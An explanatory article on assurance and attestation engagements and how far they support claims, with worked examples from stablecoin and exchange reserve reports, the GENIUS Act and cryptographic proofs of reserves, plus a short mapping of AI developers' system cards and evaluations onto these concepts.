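# Attestations, audits and how far they can support claims about AI systems

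## What an assurance report is and how strong it can be

An assurance report is an independent party's written conclusion about someone else's claim. Accountants write most of them. The best-known kind is the audit opinion on a company's yearly accounts, but accountants also report on greenhouse gas figures, computer security, labour practices and the reserves behind digital currencies. Developers of AI systems now make public claims about what their models can do and how they guard against misuse, and outside groups have begun to report on some of those claims.

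In each of these cases, a company makes a claim, an outsider signs a report on it, and a customer, regulator or investor has to decide how far to rely on that report. The signature alone is little help, because in the United States an accountant can issue an attestation report after spending months testing records or after running four checks from a list that the company helped to write.

Professional bodies define the differences in their standards. Much of the vocabulary comes from *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) standard for assurance on anything other than past financial information. The United States has its own standards, from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) and from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of listed companies. The AICPA based the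 general, examination and review sections of its standards on ISAE 3000, as the Journal of Accountancy reported.

### The parts of an engagement

The Journal of Accountancy's *New possibilities when performing attestation services* (2022) describes a fictional day care centre called Key. The rules require two carers for every ten children up to age three, and Key advertises three for every eight. Parents and regulators ask whether the advertising is accurate, and the owner turns to her accountant, Sara Jones.

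Key's management is the responsible party, because it runs the staffing and answers for it. Jones is the practitioner. The parents and regulators are the intended users, who will make decisions based on her report. The underlying subject matter is how many adults are in the playrooms with how many children. The criteria are the benchmarks for measuring it, here the three-to-eight ratio and some rule about who counts as a carer and at what hours. Key applies the criteria to the playrooms and gets a result, which the IAASB calls subject matter information and most people would call the claim. Jones then gathers evidence (rosters, sign-in sheets, payroll, perhaps a visit) and writes a conclusion.

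Jones does not conclude that Key is a good day care, or a safe one. She concludes on whether one claim matches one set of criteria, and with different criteria the answer can change while nothing changes in the playroom. If the cook counts as a carer, Key passes more easily. The IAASB gives the example of customer satisfaction, which one company may measure by complaints resolved and another by repeat purchases within three months. Both measures are legitimate, and they will not always agree. (Criteria so vague that competent people would get different results rule out an engagement altogether, at any level of assurance.)

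Someone also has to hire the practitioner, and someone has to do the measuring. The responsible party usually does both. Key would usually count its own carers and Jones would check the count, but Jones could instead count them herself and report the result. The IAASB calls the usual arrangement an attestation engagement and the alternative a direct engagement.

### Five services and how their conclusions read

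Accountants sell five services that outsiders tend to treat as the same. *Choosing the Right Service*, a brochure from the International Federation of Accountants (IFAC), compares four of them. The fifth, the examination, is an American category that the PCAOB describes in *AT Section 101, Attest Engagements*, a standard that originated in the AICPA's rules.

| Service | What the accountant does | Assurance | Form of the conclusion |
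|---|---|---|---|
| Audit of financial statements | Assesses where material errors are likely and tests in response | Reasonable | Opinion that the statements follow the accounting rules in all material respects |
| Examination of some other subject matter | Chooses from all available procedures, including inspection, observation and outside confirmation | Reasonable (the PCAOB's word is "high") | "In our opinion", followed by a positive statement |
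| Review | Mainly asks questions and analyses figures for oddities | Limited (the PCAOB's word is "moderate") | "Nothing came to our attention that caused us to believe" the claim is wrong |
| Agreed-upon procedures | Carries out only the checks on an agreed list | None | The checks and the factual findings from each |
| Compilation | Helps management prepare financial information | None | A description of the accountant's role |

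Reasonable assurance means the practitioner has reduced engagement risk to an acceptably low level. Engagement risk is the chance of signing an inappropriate conclusion when the claim is materially wrong. It has up to three components: the claim may be prone to error, the company's controls may fail to catch the error, and the practitioner's procedures may miss it. The practitioner directly influences only the last.

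The risk almost never reaches zero. Practitioners test samples, much of their evidence is persuasive rather than conclusive, and they may accept documents as genuine unless they have reason to doubt them. They also rely partly on the company's own word, since they ask management to confirm in writing that it has handed over everything relevant. The IAASB attaches no percentage to "acceptably low" and holds that the level of assurance does not ordinarily lend itself to quantification, so "reasonable assurance" does not mean a specific figure such as 95 percent.

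Limited assurance ranges from work that raises users' confidence just enough to be "clearly more than inconsequential" to work that falls just short of reasonable assurance. Two limited assurance reports with identically worded conclusions can therefore rest on very different amounts of work. For this reason, the IAASB requires the report to summarize the work performed, ordinarily in more detail than a reasonable assurance report would. This summary is probably more useful to a reader than the conclusion.

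In an examination of the day care centre, Jones might pick the days herself, match rosters against payroll and sign-in sheets, and visit unannounced. Under the PCAOB's ranking of evidence, sources outside the company generally provide more assurance than sources inside it, and what the practitioner sees or computes herself is more persuasive than what she learns indirectly. In a review, Jones would more likely ask the manager how the rota works and compare total staff hours with total child hours over a quarter. She could stop there if those figures looked fine, but if they looked wrong she would have to investigate further until she could decide either way.

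The wording of the practitioner's conclusion depends on how much work she did. After an examination, she could write that, in her opinion, Key kept to its ratio in all material respects. After a review, she could write only that nothing had come to her attention to make her believe it had not. The double negative accurately describes what she knows, because in a review she looks in fewer places and has fewer chances to notice a problem.

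Either kind of conclusion can also be modified. A qualified conclusion contains the words "except for" and names the problem. An adverse conclusion means that the claim is wrong in a way that is both material and pervasive, so stating an exception would not be enough. In a disclaimer, the practitioner reports that she could not get enough evidence and expresses no conclusion. A hurried reader can mistake a disclaimer for a mild pass because it names no error, but it adds no support for the claim.

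In an agreed-upon procedures engagement, by contrast, the practitioner and the party hiring her agree on a list of checks, she carries them out, and readers draw their own conclusions from the findings. Under the IAASB's *ISRS 4400 (Revised)* (2020), each finding must be a fact that another practitioner would also find by repeating the check. For Key, a finding might read: "We compared the roster with the sign-in sheets for ten days selected by management. On nine days the sheets showed at least three carers for every eight children. On one day they showed two." Jones gives no opinion on the other days of the year or on whether ten days were enough. She must also state that she makes no representation about whether the procedures were appropriate, and that further procedures might have revealed other matters.

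The wording rules for agreed-upon procedures reports are strict because these reports can easily sound like assurance. In *AT Section 201, Agreed-Upon Procedures Engagements*, the PCAOB forbids the phrase "nothing came to my attention", which belongs in a review report. An accountant who checked a sample of shipping documents for dates after December 31 and found none should report only that. The IAASB likewise warns against "we certify" and "we verify".

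Someone still has to judge whether the checks in an agreed-upon procedures report were the right ones. Under the PCAOB's rules, the named parties who agreed to the list of checks must do this. They accept the risk that the list was too short for their purposes, and nobody else is meant to use the report. The AICPA has since relaxed this restriction. As the Journal of Accountancy explains, an accountant working under its newer standards may issue the report for general use, including to customers who neither chose the checks nor saw the list beforehand. This is convenient for the company, but the report provides no assurance, and of the five services it is the one readers are most likely to think is stronger than it is.

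It is also the one Key bought. Key's managers wanted an opinion, or at least a review, but they had no reasonable basis of their own for the claim they were advertising. An accountant's examination cannot replace the company's own knowledge of whether its claim is true, so Jones could offer them only a list of checks.

### Why "attestation versus audit" is a loose contrast

The words "attestation" and "audit" don't indicate different strengths of assurance. People who want to play down a report often call it "only an attestation, not an audit", and sometimes they have a point, but not because of that distinction.

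An audit is a form of assurance. Management applies accounting rules (the criteria) to the company's finances (the subject matter) and produces financial statements (the claim). The auditor then gathers evidence and gives an opinion with reasonable assurance. The IAASB leaves audits out of ISAE 3000 only because it covers them in separate standards. In the US, an examination gives reasonable assurance about something other than historical financial statements. *Standards for Attestation Engagements and Reviews of Financial Statements*, from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), lists examinations, reviews and agreed-upon procedures as attestation engagements. An American attestation can therefore give anything from the reasonable assurance of an audit to no assurance.

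An audit usually differs from an examination in scope. An auditor of financial statements looks at what a company owns, what it owes and what it earned. An accountant may examine only a schedule of investment returns, with evidence just as good, but the reader then learns nothing about the company's debts. The complaint that a report is "only an attestation" is strongest when the report covers a single number, or when the engagement was actually a review or a list of checks.

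International and American standards define attestation engagements differently. For the IAASB, an attestation engagement is one where someone other than the practitioner did the measuring. The IAASB also places agreed-upon procedures outside assurance. The AICPA's *SSAE No. 21, Direct Examination Engagements* (2020) lets the practitioner do the measuring, even if the company has not measured anything itself. Both kinds of American examination give reasonable assurance, as Tysiac noted in the Journal of Accountancy. A direct examination is therefore an attestation engagement under American standards but a direct engagement under ISAE 3000. The PCAOB warns that some American state laws use "attest" in still other ways.

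Outside accounting, "attestation" has two more meanings. In the crypto industry, it loosely means an accountant's report on the reserves of an exchange or coin issuer at one date. The report might be an examination or agreed-upon procedures, and a reader can't tell which from the name. In computing, remote attestation is a signed record, produced by a piece of hardware, of which program it is running. The chip computes a fingerprint of the software and signs it with a key that the manufacturer built in or vouched for. A distant computer then verifies the signature and compares the fingerprint with the expected one. No practitioner forms an opinion. If the chip is sound, a valid signature is good evidence of which program was loaded, but it is no evidence that the program does what its maker claims.

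### Materiality, dates and independence

The phrase "in all material respects" appears in nearly every positive opinion and allows for errors that are not material. An error or omission is material if it could reasonably be expected to influence the decisions of the intended users. Few parents would choose a different day care if Key fell one carer short for half an hour because somebody was ill, but many would if it fell short every Friday afternoon. Small errors can also add up to a material one. The kind of error matters as well as its size, including whether it was deliberate, broke a law or moved a result across a stated threshold. If a company has promised to act when a test score reaches a certain level, a two-point error matters much more when the reported score is just below that level than when it is far away.

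Materiality depends on what users need, so the threshold is the same in a review as in an examination of the same claim, although the reviewer does less work to find errors. The threshold applies only to the part of the company's information that the report covers. In agreed-upon procedures, materiality does not apply unless the parties define a limit in advance, and the PCAOB requires the practitioner to report every finding, however small.

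Dates also limit a conclusion. A claim can concern a point in time ("on December 31") or a period ("during the year ended December 31"), and the two need different evidence. Key might easily meet its ratio on December 31 because half the children are away for the holidays. To reach a conclusion about the whole year, Jones would need evidence from across the year. In either case, she has no duty to carry out further procedures after she has dated the report. For controls, the IAASB suggests warning readers that a finding about the past does not carry over into future periods, because conditions change and staff grow lax. This warning matters more for a product that its maker updates every few weeks.

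Under the accountants' international code of ethics, an independent practitioner's judgment must be free of influences that could compromise it, and must also appear so to an informed outsider. The code deals with shareholdings, loans, family ties, recent employment with the client, consulting work for the client and the relative size of the fee. The responsible party usually pays the practitioner, and this does not by itself breach the code.

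The code does not require independence for agreed-upon procedures. Under ISRS 4400, a practitioner who is not required to be independent, and has not agreed to be, must say so in the report, but readers can easily miss that sentence. The PCAOB does require independence for the same service, so two similar lists of checks may differ in whether the practitioner had to be independent.

Few accountants could judge a test of an AI model without help. They may bring in specialists, but they must assess the specialists' competence and objectivity, and they alone remain responsible for the conclusion. The IAASB (2026) has made narrow amendments to ISAE 3000 and ISRS 4400 on the use of outside experts.

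### The AI developer's own documents

Three terms come up often in claims about AI systems. An evaluation is a test of a model's capabilities, behaviour or safeguards under stated conditions. A system card is the document a developer publishes alongside a model to describe the model, its tests and their results. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

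In accountants' terms, a system card or safety case that the developer wrote is a claim by the responsible party, however long, candid and full of data it is. A company's financial statements are likewise its own account until an auditor has reported on them. An evaluation is a measurement, and its standing depends on who ran it and on what terms. If the developer runs the test and an outsider checks the work, the arrangement resembles an attestation engagement in the IAASB's sense. If the outsider runs the test, decides how much testing is enough and is willing to state a conclusion, it resembles a direct engagement. An outside laboratory that runs a fixed set of tests at the developer's request and reports only the scores has done something closer to agreed-upon procedures.

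## Reading a report on reserves at a single date

Reserve reports in the crypto industry are short, and several have gone badly enough for regulators to publish what was happening behind them. Stablecoin issuers and exchanges commission these reports. A stablecoin issuer sells digital tokens that it promises to redeem at a fixed price, usually one dollar, and holds reserves to pay for the redemptions. An exchange holds its customers' coins. The report compares some of what the company holds with some of what it owes at one moment, but customers usually want to know whether they could get their money back next month.

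### What to check

1. Find out which engagement it was. The title rarely settles this, so look for the standard the accountant worked under and the form of the conclusion: "in our opinion" for an examination, or a bare table of findings for agreed-upon procedures. A letter from a bank, or a statement from the issuer itself, is not an accountant's engagement at all.
2. Find out who chose the date and the procedures. A company that knows the date in advance can prepare for it. A date that the accountant picks, and reveals only afterwards, is much harder to game.
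3. List what the accountant counted on each side. For assets, this means which ones, at what value, in whose custody, and whether another creditor has a claim on them. For liabilities, check whether the total includes loans and other debts or only tokens and customer balances. Check also which legal entity the figures describe.
4. Look at the day before and the day after. Transfers on a blockchain are public, so an outsider can sometimes do this for crypto assets. Nobody outside can do it for a bank account, and the report has to cover those days itself or leave the question open.

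### How a one-day loan produces a pass

Suppose an issuer called Pell has sold 100 million tokens at one dollar each. It holds $70 million in a bank account and has spent the rest. Its accountant reports on the last day of each month. On June 30, Pell borrows $30 million from a friendly company, and it repays the money on July 1.

| $ millions | June 29 | June 30 | July 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash in the bank | 70 | 100 | 70 |
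| Owed to token holders | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Owed to the lender | 0 | 30 | 0 |
| Cash as a share of tokens | 70% | 100% | 70% |
| Cash minus all debts | −30 | −30 | −30 |

The accountant compares cash with tokens on June 30 and correctly finds that Pell is fully backed. The bank would confirm the balance. But Pell could arrange that balance cheaply by borrowing $30 million overnight, since one night's interest at 10 percent a year is about $8,200.

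The last row of the table never changes. An accountant who counted every debt would find the shortfall from the June 30 figures alone. An accountant who counted only cash and tokens, but chose the day without telling Pell, would find it on 29 of the 30 days in June. Anyone who read the bank statement for the first week of July would see $30 million leaving.

A variant is harder to detect. Suppose Pell lent the missing $30 million to a sister company in return for an IOU instead of spending it. The sister company repays the loan on June 30 and borrows the money again on July 1. Counting the IOU, Pell has $100 million in total assets every day, so even a complete balance sheet shows no shortfall. There is still a shortfall if the sister company can't pay, and Pell has misled customers if it told them the reserves were cash. To judge either point, a reader needs a breakdown of the reserves and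 a list of dealings with related companies.

### Tether in 2017 and 2018

Tether issues USDT, the largest stablecoin, and is affiliated with the exchange Bitfinex. In February 2021 both companies settled with the New York Attorney General, who had alleged that they misrepresented the tokens' backing. The penalty was $18.5 million, according to the law firm Hunton's summary, *New York Attorney General Announces Settlement with Bitfinex*.

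The Attorney General's press release, reproduced in 100percentbronx's *Bitfinex and Tether Must Submit to Mandatory Reporting* (2021), describes two "verifications". Tether publicized the first in 2017 as an interim look at its cash, which had arrived in its account only on the morning of the verification. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US derivatives markets, issued its own order against Tether later in 2021. Verdict reported that, according to the CFTC, Bitfinex had moved $382 million into a bank account before the reserve check.

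On November 1, 2018, Tether announced the second verification and linked to a letter of the same date from Deltec, its bank in the Bahamas. According to the letter, tethers were fully backed by cash, one dollar for each token. The next day Tether began moving money out. It eventually transferred hundreds of millions of dollars to Bitfinex, according to The Full FX's *Bitfinex and Tether, Fined, Banned, in New York*. Bitfinex needed the money to cover funds that Crypto Capital, a payments company, had taken. In a passage of the settlement published by cryptonewz (2021), the Attorney General found that from November 2 Tether again had less than a dollar in the bank for each token.

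The money was in the account on the day of the 2017 check, and the regulators' complaint about the 2018 letter concerns what Tether did next, so neither verification relied on a false bank balance. Both checks were too narrow, since each covered a single day on which Tether knew somebody would look. Tether also misdescribed them. "Verification" suggests that an outsider had tested the ongoing claim that every token was backed by a dollar, which a bank's letter about one day cannot do.

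The companies' lawyer, Charles Michael, replied that the findings concerned only "the nature and timing of certain disclosures". He pointed out that the Attorney General had not found that Tether ever issued tokens without backing. This is a fair reading of the settlement. But while an IOU from Bitfinex is a kind of backing, as in Pell's second scheme, Tether had promised dollars in a bank. The CFTC found that Tether had counted unsecured receivables (money others owed it, with no collateral) and other non-cash assets in its reserves without disclosing this.

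The CFTC also looked at many days, which a single-date report cannot do. In a 26-month sample from 2016 through 2018, Tether held enough ordinary currency in its accounts to back the tokens in circulation on only 27.6 percent of the days. An accountant who picked one of those days at random would have had about a 72 percent chance of finding a shortfall. With three days picked independently, the chance would have been about 98 percent. Checking three days instead of one would have taken very little extra work, though these odds hold only if Tether did not choose the days.

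### Mazars and Binance in December 2022

After the exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, its competitors hurried to show that they still held their customers' coins. Binance hired the South African branch of the accounting firm Mazars, whose five-page *Binance POR Report 7 December 2022* (2022) is an unusually good report to practice reading because most of its limits are easy to see.

Mazars's work for Binance was an agreed-upon procedures engagement under ISRS 4400, so Mazars gave no opinion. Mazars also disclosed that it did not have to meet any independence requirements. Binance asked for figures as of 23:59:59 UTC on November 22. The engagement covered only bitcoin and two "wrapped" versions of it, which are tokens that represent bitcoin on other blockchains. It excluded customers' other coins and all of Binance's other debts.

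Mazars reported two answers to the main question, and an appendix to its report gives the balances behind them.

| Bitcoin, including wrapped bitcoin | Amount |
|---|---|
| Customers' balances | 597,602 |
| Customers' balances after subtracting bitcoin lent to other customers | 575,742 |
| Held by Binance | 582,486 |
| Holdings as a share of the first figure | 97% |
| Holdings as a share of the second figure | 101% |

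The gap between the two ratios comes from about 21,860 bitcoin that Binance had lent to customers. Binance has a small surplus if those borrowers repay. Otherwise it has to sell their collateral, which consisted of assets that Mazars had left out of scope. To address this, the last procedure required Mazars to obtain a list from management and make sure that the collateral was worth more than the loans. In the corresponding finding, Mazars reports that it obtained the list, and for what purpose, but gives no totals and does not explicitly state that the collateral was enough. That claim appears instead in an earlier finding, which describes the loans as over-collateralized, and in a footnote where Binance's management gives the same assurance.

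Mazars compared Binance's records with the blockchains and would have reported only differences above 1 percent. One percent of the holdings is about 5,800 bitcoin, nearly as much as the entire surplus of about 6,700 behind the 101 percent figure. Mazars also tested whether Binance controlled the addresses. The strongest test was to tell management to move a particular sum at a particular time and watch it move. For some busy addresses on two of the blockchains, however, Mazars only looked up whether public websites had labelled them as Binance's. It acknowledged in a footnote that those websites do not check who holds the private keys, the secret codes needed to move the coins.

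(Mazars also built a Merkle tree, a data structure that lets each customer check that the total included their balance.)

None of this makes the findings wrong. The ratios follow from the balances, and a careful reader could learn that Binance probably controlled about 580,000 bitcoin. An accounting professor told CoinDesk that the report was "worthless", according to Fortune's *Binance says full audit of balance sheet to be delayed* (2023). That seems too harsh, but the report was too narrow to show whether Binance was solvent, which is what customers wanted to know.

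People also misdescribed the Mazars report. Fortune called it an "audit" in the same article, and NPR (2022) reported that Binance used it to indicate that the company had enough to cover customers' deposits. Mazars's own wording made such misreadings more likely. The opening sentence offers customers "additional transparency and reassurance", and a footnote calls the work an "attestation".

Within days, Mazars stopped this kind of work for all its crypto clients. *Auditing firm cuts ties with crypto clients*, from Web3 Is Going Just Great, recorded that the Binance report had disappeared from the firm's website by December 16. Mazars said it stopped because of how the public understood such reports. It told NPR that they "do not constitute either an assurance or an audit opinion", and it had put almost the same words in the report nine days earlier. The deletion was therefore not evidence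 that Binance's bitcoin was missing, though many people took it as a bad sign.

### TrueUSD and the quality of reserves

A reserve can be large enough but held in the wrong kind of asset. In September 2024 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) settled charges against TrueCoin, which had issued the stablecoin TrueUSD, and TrustToken, which ran a related lending service. According to the SEC's *TrueCoin LLC and TrustToken, Inc* (2024), the companies had claimed that dollars or their equivalent fully backed the token. By about March 2022, after an offshore company had bought the TrueUSD business, TrueCoin and the buyer had put more than half a billion dollars of the backing into a speculative offshore fund. Global Trade Review's *Stablecoin invested 99% of reserves in trade finance fund* identified the fund as a trade finance fund, which lends against shipments and invoices.

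The SEC alleged that TrueCoin and TrustToken knew by the autumn of 2022 that the fund was having trouble paying investors back, but kept describing the token as backed one for one. By September 2024, the fund held 99 percent of the reserves. The two companies neither admitted nor denied the allegations, and paid about $700,000 in total to cover penalties, the repayment of profits, and interest.

The SEC charged the companies over their own statements to investors and did not mention any accountant's report, so the case is evidence of a misdescribed reserve, not of an accountant's error. An accountant who compared the stated value of the fund units with the number of tokens could have found a perfect match. Looking at the day before and the day after would not have revealed the problem either, because the money sat in the same fund for years. To find it, an accountant would have needed to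 make the third check on the list, which covers what the assets were and how quickly the issuer could turn them into dollars.

The meaning of a reserve report depends on its criteria, which issuers have often written themselves. Jeffrey Johanns, a former risk manager at the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers, explains in *What Does the GENIUS Act Require of Accountants?* (2025) that in an examination, management's own criteria replace the accounting rules that govern an audit. If an issuer defines "equivalent to dollars" loosely enough, an accountant can honestly report that the issuer met the definition. In 2025, the AICPA published criteria for stablecoin reporting that give issuers a common basis for presenting their tokens and the assets available to redeem them. A reader should check whether a report uses those criteria or the issuer's own.

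### What the GENIUS Act changes

The United States passed its first federal law on stablecoins, the GENIUS Act, in July 2025. Its text, U.S. Congress' *119th Congress Public Law 27*, answers several questions that readers of older reports had to ask.

The Act requires an issuer to hold at least one dollar of reserves for each dollar of tokens. The reserves it allows include cash, bank deposits that the issuer can withdraw on request, Treasury securities that mature within 93 days, certain overnight loans backed by Treasuries, and money market funds that hold only such assets. Neither an offshore trade finance fund nor an IOU from a sister company would qualify. Issuers may use the reserves only for certain purposes, such as redeeming tokens (Congressional Research Service, 2026).

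Every month the issuer must publish the number of tokens outstanding and the amount and composition of the reserves, including where custodians hold them. A registered accounting firm must examine the month-end report. The chief executive and chief financial officer must certify that the report is accurate, and knowingly certifying a false report is a crime. Unless it already reports to the SEC as a public company, an issuer with more than $50 billion of tokens outstanding must also prepare full yearly accounts, disclose its dealings with related parties, have the accounts audited to PCAOB standards and publish them on its website.

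This is a large improvement on a bank letter, because an examination gives reasonable assurance, while Binance's list of procedures gave no assurance. But the public still sees only month-end figures, and the issuer knows the dates in advance. Pell would be breaking the law on all the other days of June, yet its report for June 30 could be accurate, and its officers could arguably certify it without lying. A good examiner would look for a sudden deposit just before the date, but Congress did not explicitly require this check. Pell is also far too small for the yearly audit requirement to apply.

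Supervisors may see more than the public does. In June, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, proposed weekly and quarterly reporting forms in *GENIUS Act* (2026). The weekly data on activity and reserves would be confidential, according to regalert.today's *OCC Bulletin 2026-24* (2026). Pell's regulator could then see the 70 percent in the middle of the month, but Pell's customers could not.

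It is also unclear who would check the examiners. Johanns notes that the PCAOB has publicly said it has no authority to inspect reports on reserves. Congress required the examining firm to register with the PCAOB but did not say which standards it must follow, and most firms use the AICPA's. Registration alone is little evidence of the quality of a firm's work. The Act's examination clause also mistakenly refers to a monthly report under "paragraph (1)(D)", when the list in that paragraph stops at (C).

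As of early December 2026, these duties are not yet in force. The Act takes effect on January 18, 2027, or 120 days after the regulators issue their final rules, whichever is earlier (Compliance Alliance, *Summary of OCC Proposed Rule Implementing the GENIUS Act*, 2026). The Comptroller's office issued its final rule in October, effective January 18, 2027 (*OCC Issues Final Rule Implementing GENIUS Act Stablecoin Framework*, 2026). That rule covers reserves, audits and reports for the issuers the office regulates. Rules on money laundering and sanctions will follow separately.

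### Tether's full audit

In 2021 the CFTC found that Tether had falsely promised routine professional audits. For years afterwards Tether published quarterly reports on its reserves instead, and blamed the lack of an audit on the large accounting firms' worries about their reputations and the absence of standard crypto rules. Investors eventually pressed for an audit, and in March 2026 Tether (2026) announced that it had engaged one of the Big Four accounting firms. On the same day, Bloomberg's *Tether’s Landmark Fundraise on Hold as Crypto Giant Seeks Audit* (2026) reported that Tether's plan to raise up to $20 billion was on hold pending the audit's result.

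On August 13, 2026, Tether announced that KPMG had audited its 2025 accounts and given an unqualified opinion, meaning one with no exceptions. *Tether completes first full independent audit from KPMG* (2026) reported that KPMG confirmed this by email and declined to comment further. The audit covered income, cash flows and equity as well as the balance sheet. According to COIN360, Tether said that KPMG had also looked at ownership records, valuations and counterparties. Those checks are where an auditor would find a borrowed deposit or a doubtful IOU, so the audit is much stronger evidence than anything Tether had offered before.

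Tether has published neither the accounts nor the opinion letter. The Defiant's *Tether Clears First Full Audit From KPMG Without Publishing the Statements* reports that the opinion covers the company in El Salvador that issues the tokens, and that KPMG followed AICPA standards. The GENIUS Act would require a licensed US issuer of Tether's size to have its accounts audited to PCAOB standards and to publish them. A Korean news report, *테더 골드, KPMG 감사서 적정 의견…22억 달러 금 확인했지만 보고서는 비공개* (채, 2026), says that in November KPMG also gave a clean opinion on the 2025 accounts of the company behind Tether's gold token, and that Tether kept that report private too.

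Roberts (2026) writes in *Tether has the gold* that the August audit "should finally put to rest" the suspicion that USDT lacks proper backing. The audit should end the suspicion that Tether could never pass one, but the opinion concerns 2025, and outsiders still cannot see what assets KPMG found in the reserves or how it valued them. Roberts gives the audited excess of reserves over liabilities as $6.8 billion. Tether had put it at $6.3 billion in an earlier report for the same year-end by the accounting firm BDO. Different accounting rules may well explain the difference, but readers cannot check this while the audited accounts remain private.

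## Checking a cryptographic proof of reserves

The Merkle tree in Mazars's report on Binance is part of a scheme that lets customers do some of an accountant's work themselves. An exchange proves that it controls certain coins (the proof of assets). It also publicly commits to everything it owes its customers, in a form that lets each customer check their own balance (the proof of liabilities). The exchange passes if the coins are worth at least as much as the combined balances. Binance, Kraken, OKX and Gate.io all offer a version of this, according to *Mitigating Collusion in Proofs of Liabilities* (Mohamed and Karame, 2026).

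Proving assets is the simpler half of a proof of reserves. The exchange uses an address's private key to sign a message that an outsider has just chosen, or it moves an agreed sum, as in Mazars's strongest test. According to *Provisions* (Dagher, Bünz and colleagues, 2015), Mt. Gox, once the largest exchange, moved more than 420,000 bitcoin in 2011 to calm its customers. The transfer showed what Mt. Gox held but not what it owed. Mt. Gox never repeated it, and went bankrupt in 2014 after losing more than $450 million of customers' assets.

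### A tree with four customers

Suppose an exchange owes Ana 5 bitcoin, Ben 3, Chloe 10 and Dev 2, a total of 20. It commits to these balances using a hash function, which turns any data into a short fingerprint. Changing the data changes the fingerprint, and with a good hash function nobody can find two inputs with the same fingerprint. The exchange builds a Merkle sum tree from the bottom up.

| Part of the tree | Balance | What the hash covers |
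|---|---|---|
| Four leaves, one per customer | 5, 3, 10, 2 | The balance, the customer's ID and a random number |
| Ana and Ben's node | 8 | The sum 8 and the hashes of both leaves |
| Chloe and Dev's node | 12 | The sum 12 and the hashes of both leaves |
| Root | 20 | The sum 20 and the hashes of both nodes |

The exchange publishes the root, then sends Chloe her random number, the balance and hash of the leaf next to hers, and the balance and hash of the node for the other pair. Chloe computes her leaf from her balance of 10. She adds the neighboring leaf's 2 to get 12 and computes that node's hash, then adds the other pair's 8 to get 20 and computes the root's hash. If her result matches the published root, the total includes her balance. With a million customers, she would need about 20 steps, which software can do almost instantly.

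Now suppose the exchange has only 17 bitcoin. It can enter Ben's balance as zero and publish a root of 17, and Ana, Chloe and Dev will still find their balances included. Ben would notice the error only if he checked his own balance.

### How likely somebody is to notice

If the exchange leaves out *m* customers, and each of them checks independently with probability *p*, the chance that at least one notices is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*m*. With *p* at 0.5 percent and 200 missing accounts, that is about 63 percent. Jump Crypto's *Statistical Attacks on Proof of Solvency* (2022) points out that with *p* at 1 percent, 69 missing accounts give even odds of discovery and 500 make it almost certain. If customers do check independently at these rates, a small fraction of them could expose a large omission at an exchange with millions of customers.

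The chance of discovering missing accounts depends heavily on *p*, the share of customers who check, which is hard to know. *LPOR* (2026), which proposes an easier check, considers 100 missing accounts out of 10 million. If between 0.01 and 0.1 percent of customers check an ordinary tree, the chance is between 1 and 10 percent. If the easier check raises participation to between 0.5 and 5 percent, the chance is between 39 and 99 percent. These participation rates are assumptions, and they account for the whole improvement.

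The formula for the chance of discovery does not include the size of the missing balances. An exchange that hides $100 million of debt by zeroing 200 accounts has a 63 percent chance of being discovered. If it owes the whole sum to one customer, the chance is 0.5 percent. Large customers probably check more often, as Dagher and colleagues observe, but the scheme does not guarantee this.

Independence is also doubtful, because customers usually fetch their proofs from the exchange's own website. The exchange can record who checks and leave people who never do out of the tree. It may also be able to withstand a few complaints, since some customers will misread a snapshot because they have traded since, and some may lie. A customer who is missing from the tree usually can't prove it, because the balance was just an entry in the exchange's database.

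Jump Crypto modelled both problems. In its example, 5 percent of customers might check, and each of those does so 20 percent of the time, so on average 1 percent of all customers check. The table gives the number of accounts an exchange could leave out with a 90 percent chance of going undetected. The exchange's ability to predict who will check ranges from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect).

| Complaints needed before anyone acts | Prediction 0 | Prediction 0.9 | Prediction 0.99 |
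|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 105 | 1,054 |
| 10 | 624 | 6,223 | 62,214 |
| 50 | 4,122 | 41,183 | 411,795 |

The simple formula describes the case in the top left of the table, with 10 accounts. Even the middle of the table is far from that case, though Jump does not argue that the bottom right corner is realistic.

Customers may also check more in some months than in others. Suppose nobody checks in half of all months, and 1 percent check in the other half because of alarming news. The average checking rate is still 0.5 percent, but the average chance that someone notices 200 missing accounts falls from 63 to about 43 percent. An exchange can lower that chance further by publishing its proofs in quiet months.

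A customer can help the exchange cheat. Mohamed and Karame describe an exchange that privately agrees with a customer to enter her balance as zero. She promises not to check the entry, and in return the exchange pays her extra and lets her withdraw first if it gets into trouble. If she gets nervous, she can still check and complain that the exchange cheated her. Mohamed and Karame call the deal risk-free and argue that a rational customer would always accept it. That seems too strong, since she would have to persuade somebody that the exchange owes her money even though its published records show a zero. Still, the exchange needs only a few large customers willing to take the risk.

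Some remedies are fairly easy to adopt. The exchange can send every customer a proof without being asked, or let an outside company distribute them. *Distributed Auditing Proofs of Liabilities* (Chalkias, Lewi and colleagues, 2020) recommends private information retrieval, a technique for fetching a record from a database without revealing to the database's owner which record was fetched. A reader of a proof of reserves should find out how customers get their individual proofs, whose software they use to check them, and who investigates when a check fails.

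### When everybody checks and the total is still wrong

The tree described above, originally designed by Gregory Maxwell and Peter Todd, has a flaw that individual customers' checks cannot expose, however many are made. Hu, Zhang and Guo (2019) described an attack on this design and proposed a repair in *Breaking the binding*.

The problem is that the hash of Chloe and Dev's node covers the sum of their balances, but not each balance separately. Chloe also can't tell whether the balance she sees for Dev matches the hash she sees for him, because she doesn't know his ID or random number. The exchange can therefore show each customer different figures for the rest of the tree.

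| Customer | Own balance | Neighbour's balance, as shown | Other pair's total, as shown | Resulting total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 5 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| Ben | 3 | 2 | 5 | 10 |
| Chloe | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Dev | 2 | 8 | 0 | 10 |

All four customers find their correct balances, compute the same hashes and arrive at the same root. Yet the exchange has declared debts of only 10 bitcoin, the size of the largest single balance, when it owes 20. The customers could discover this only by comparing what the exchange had shown each of them.

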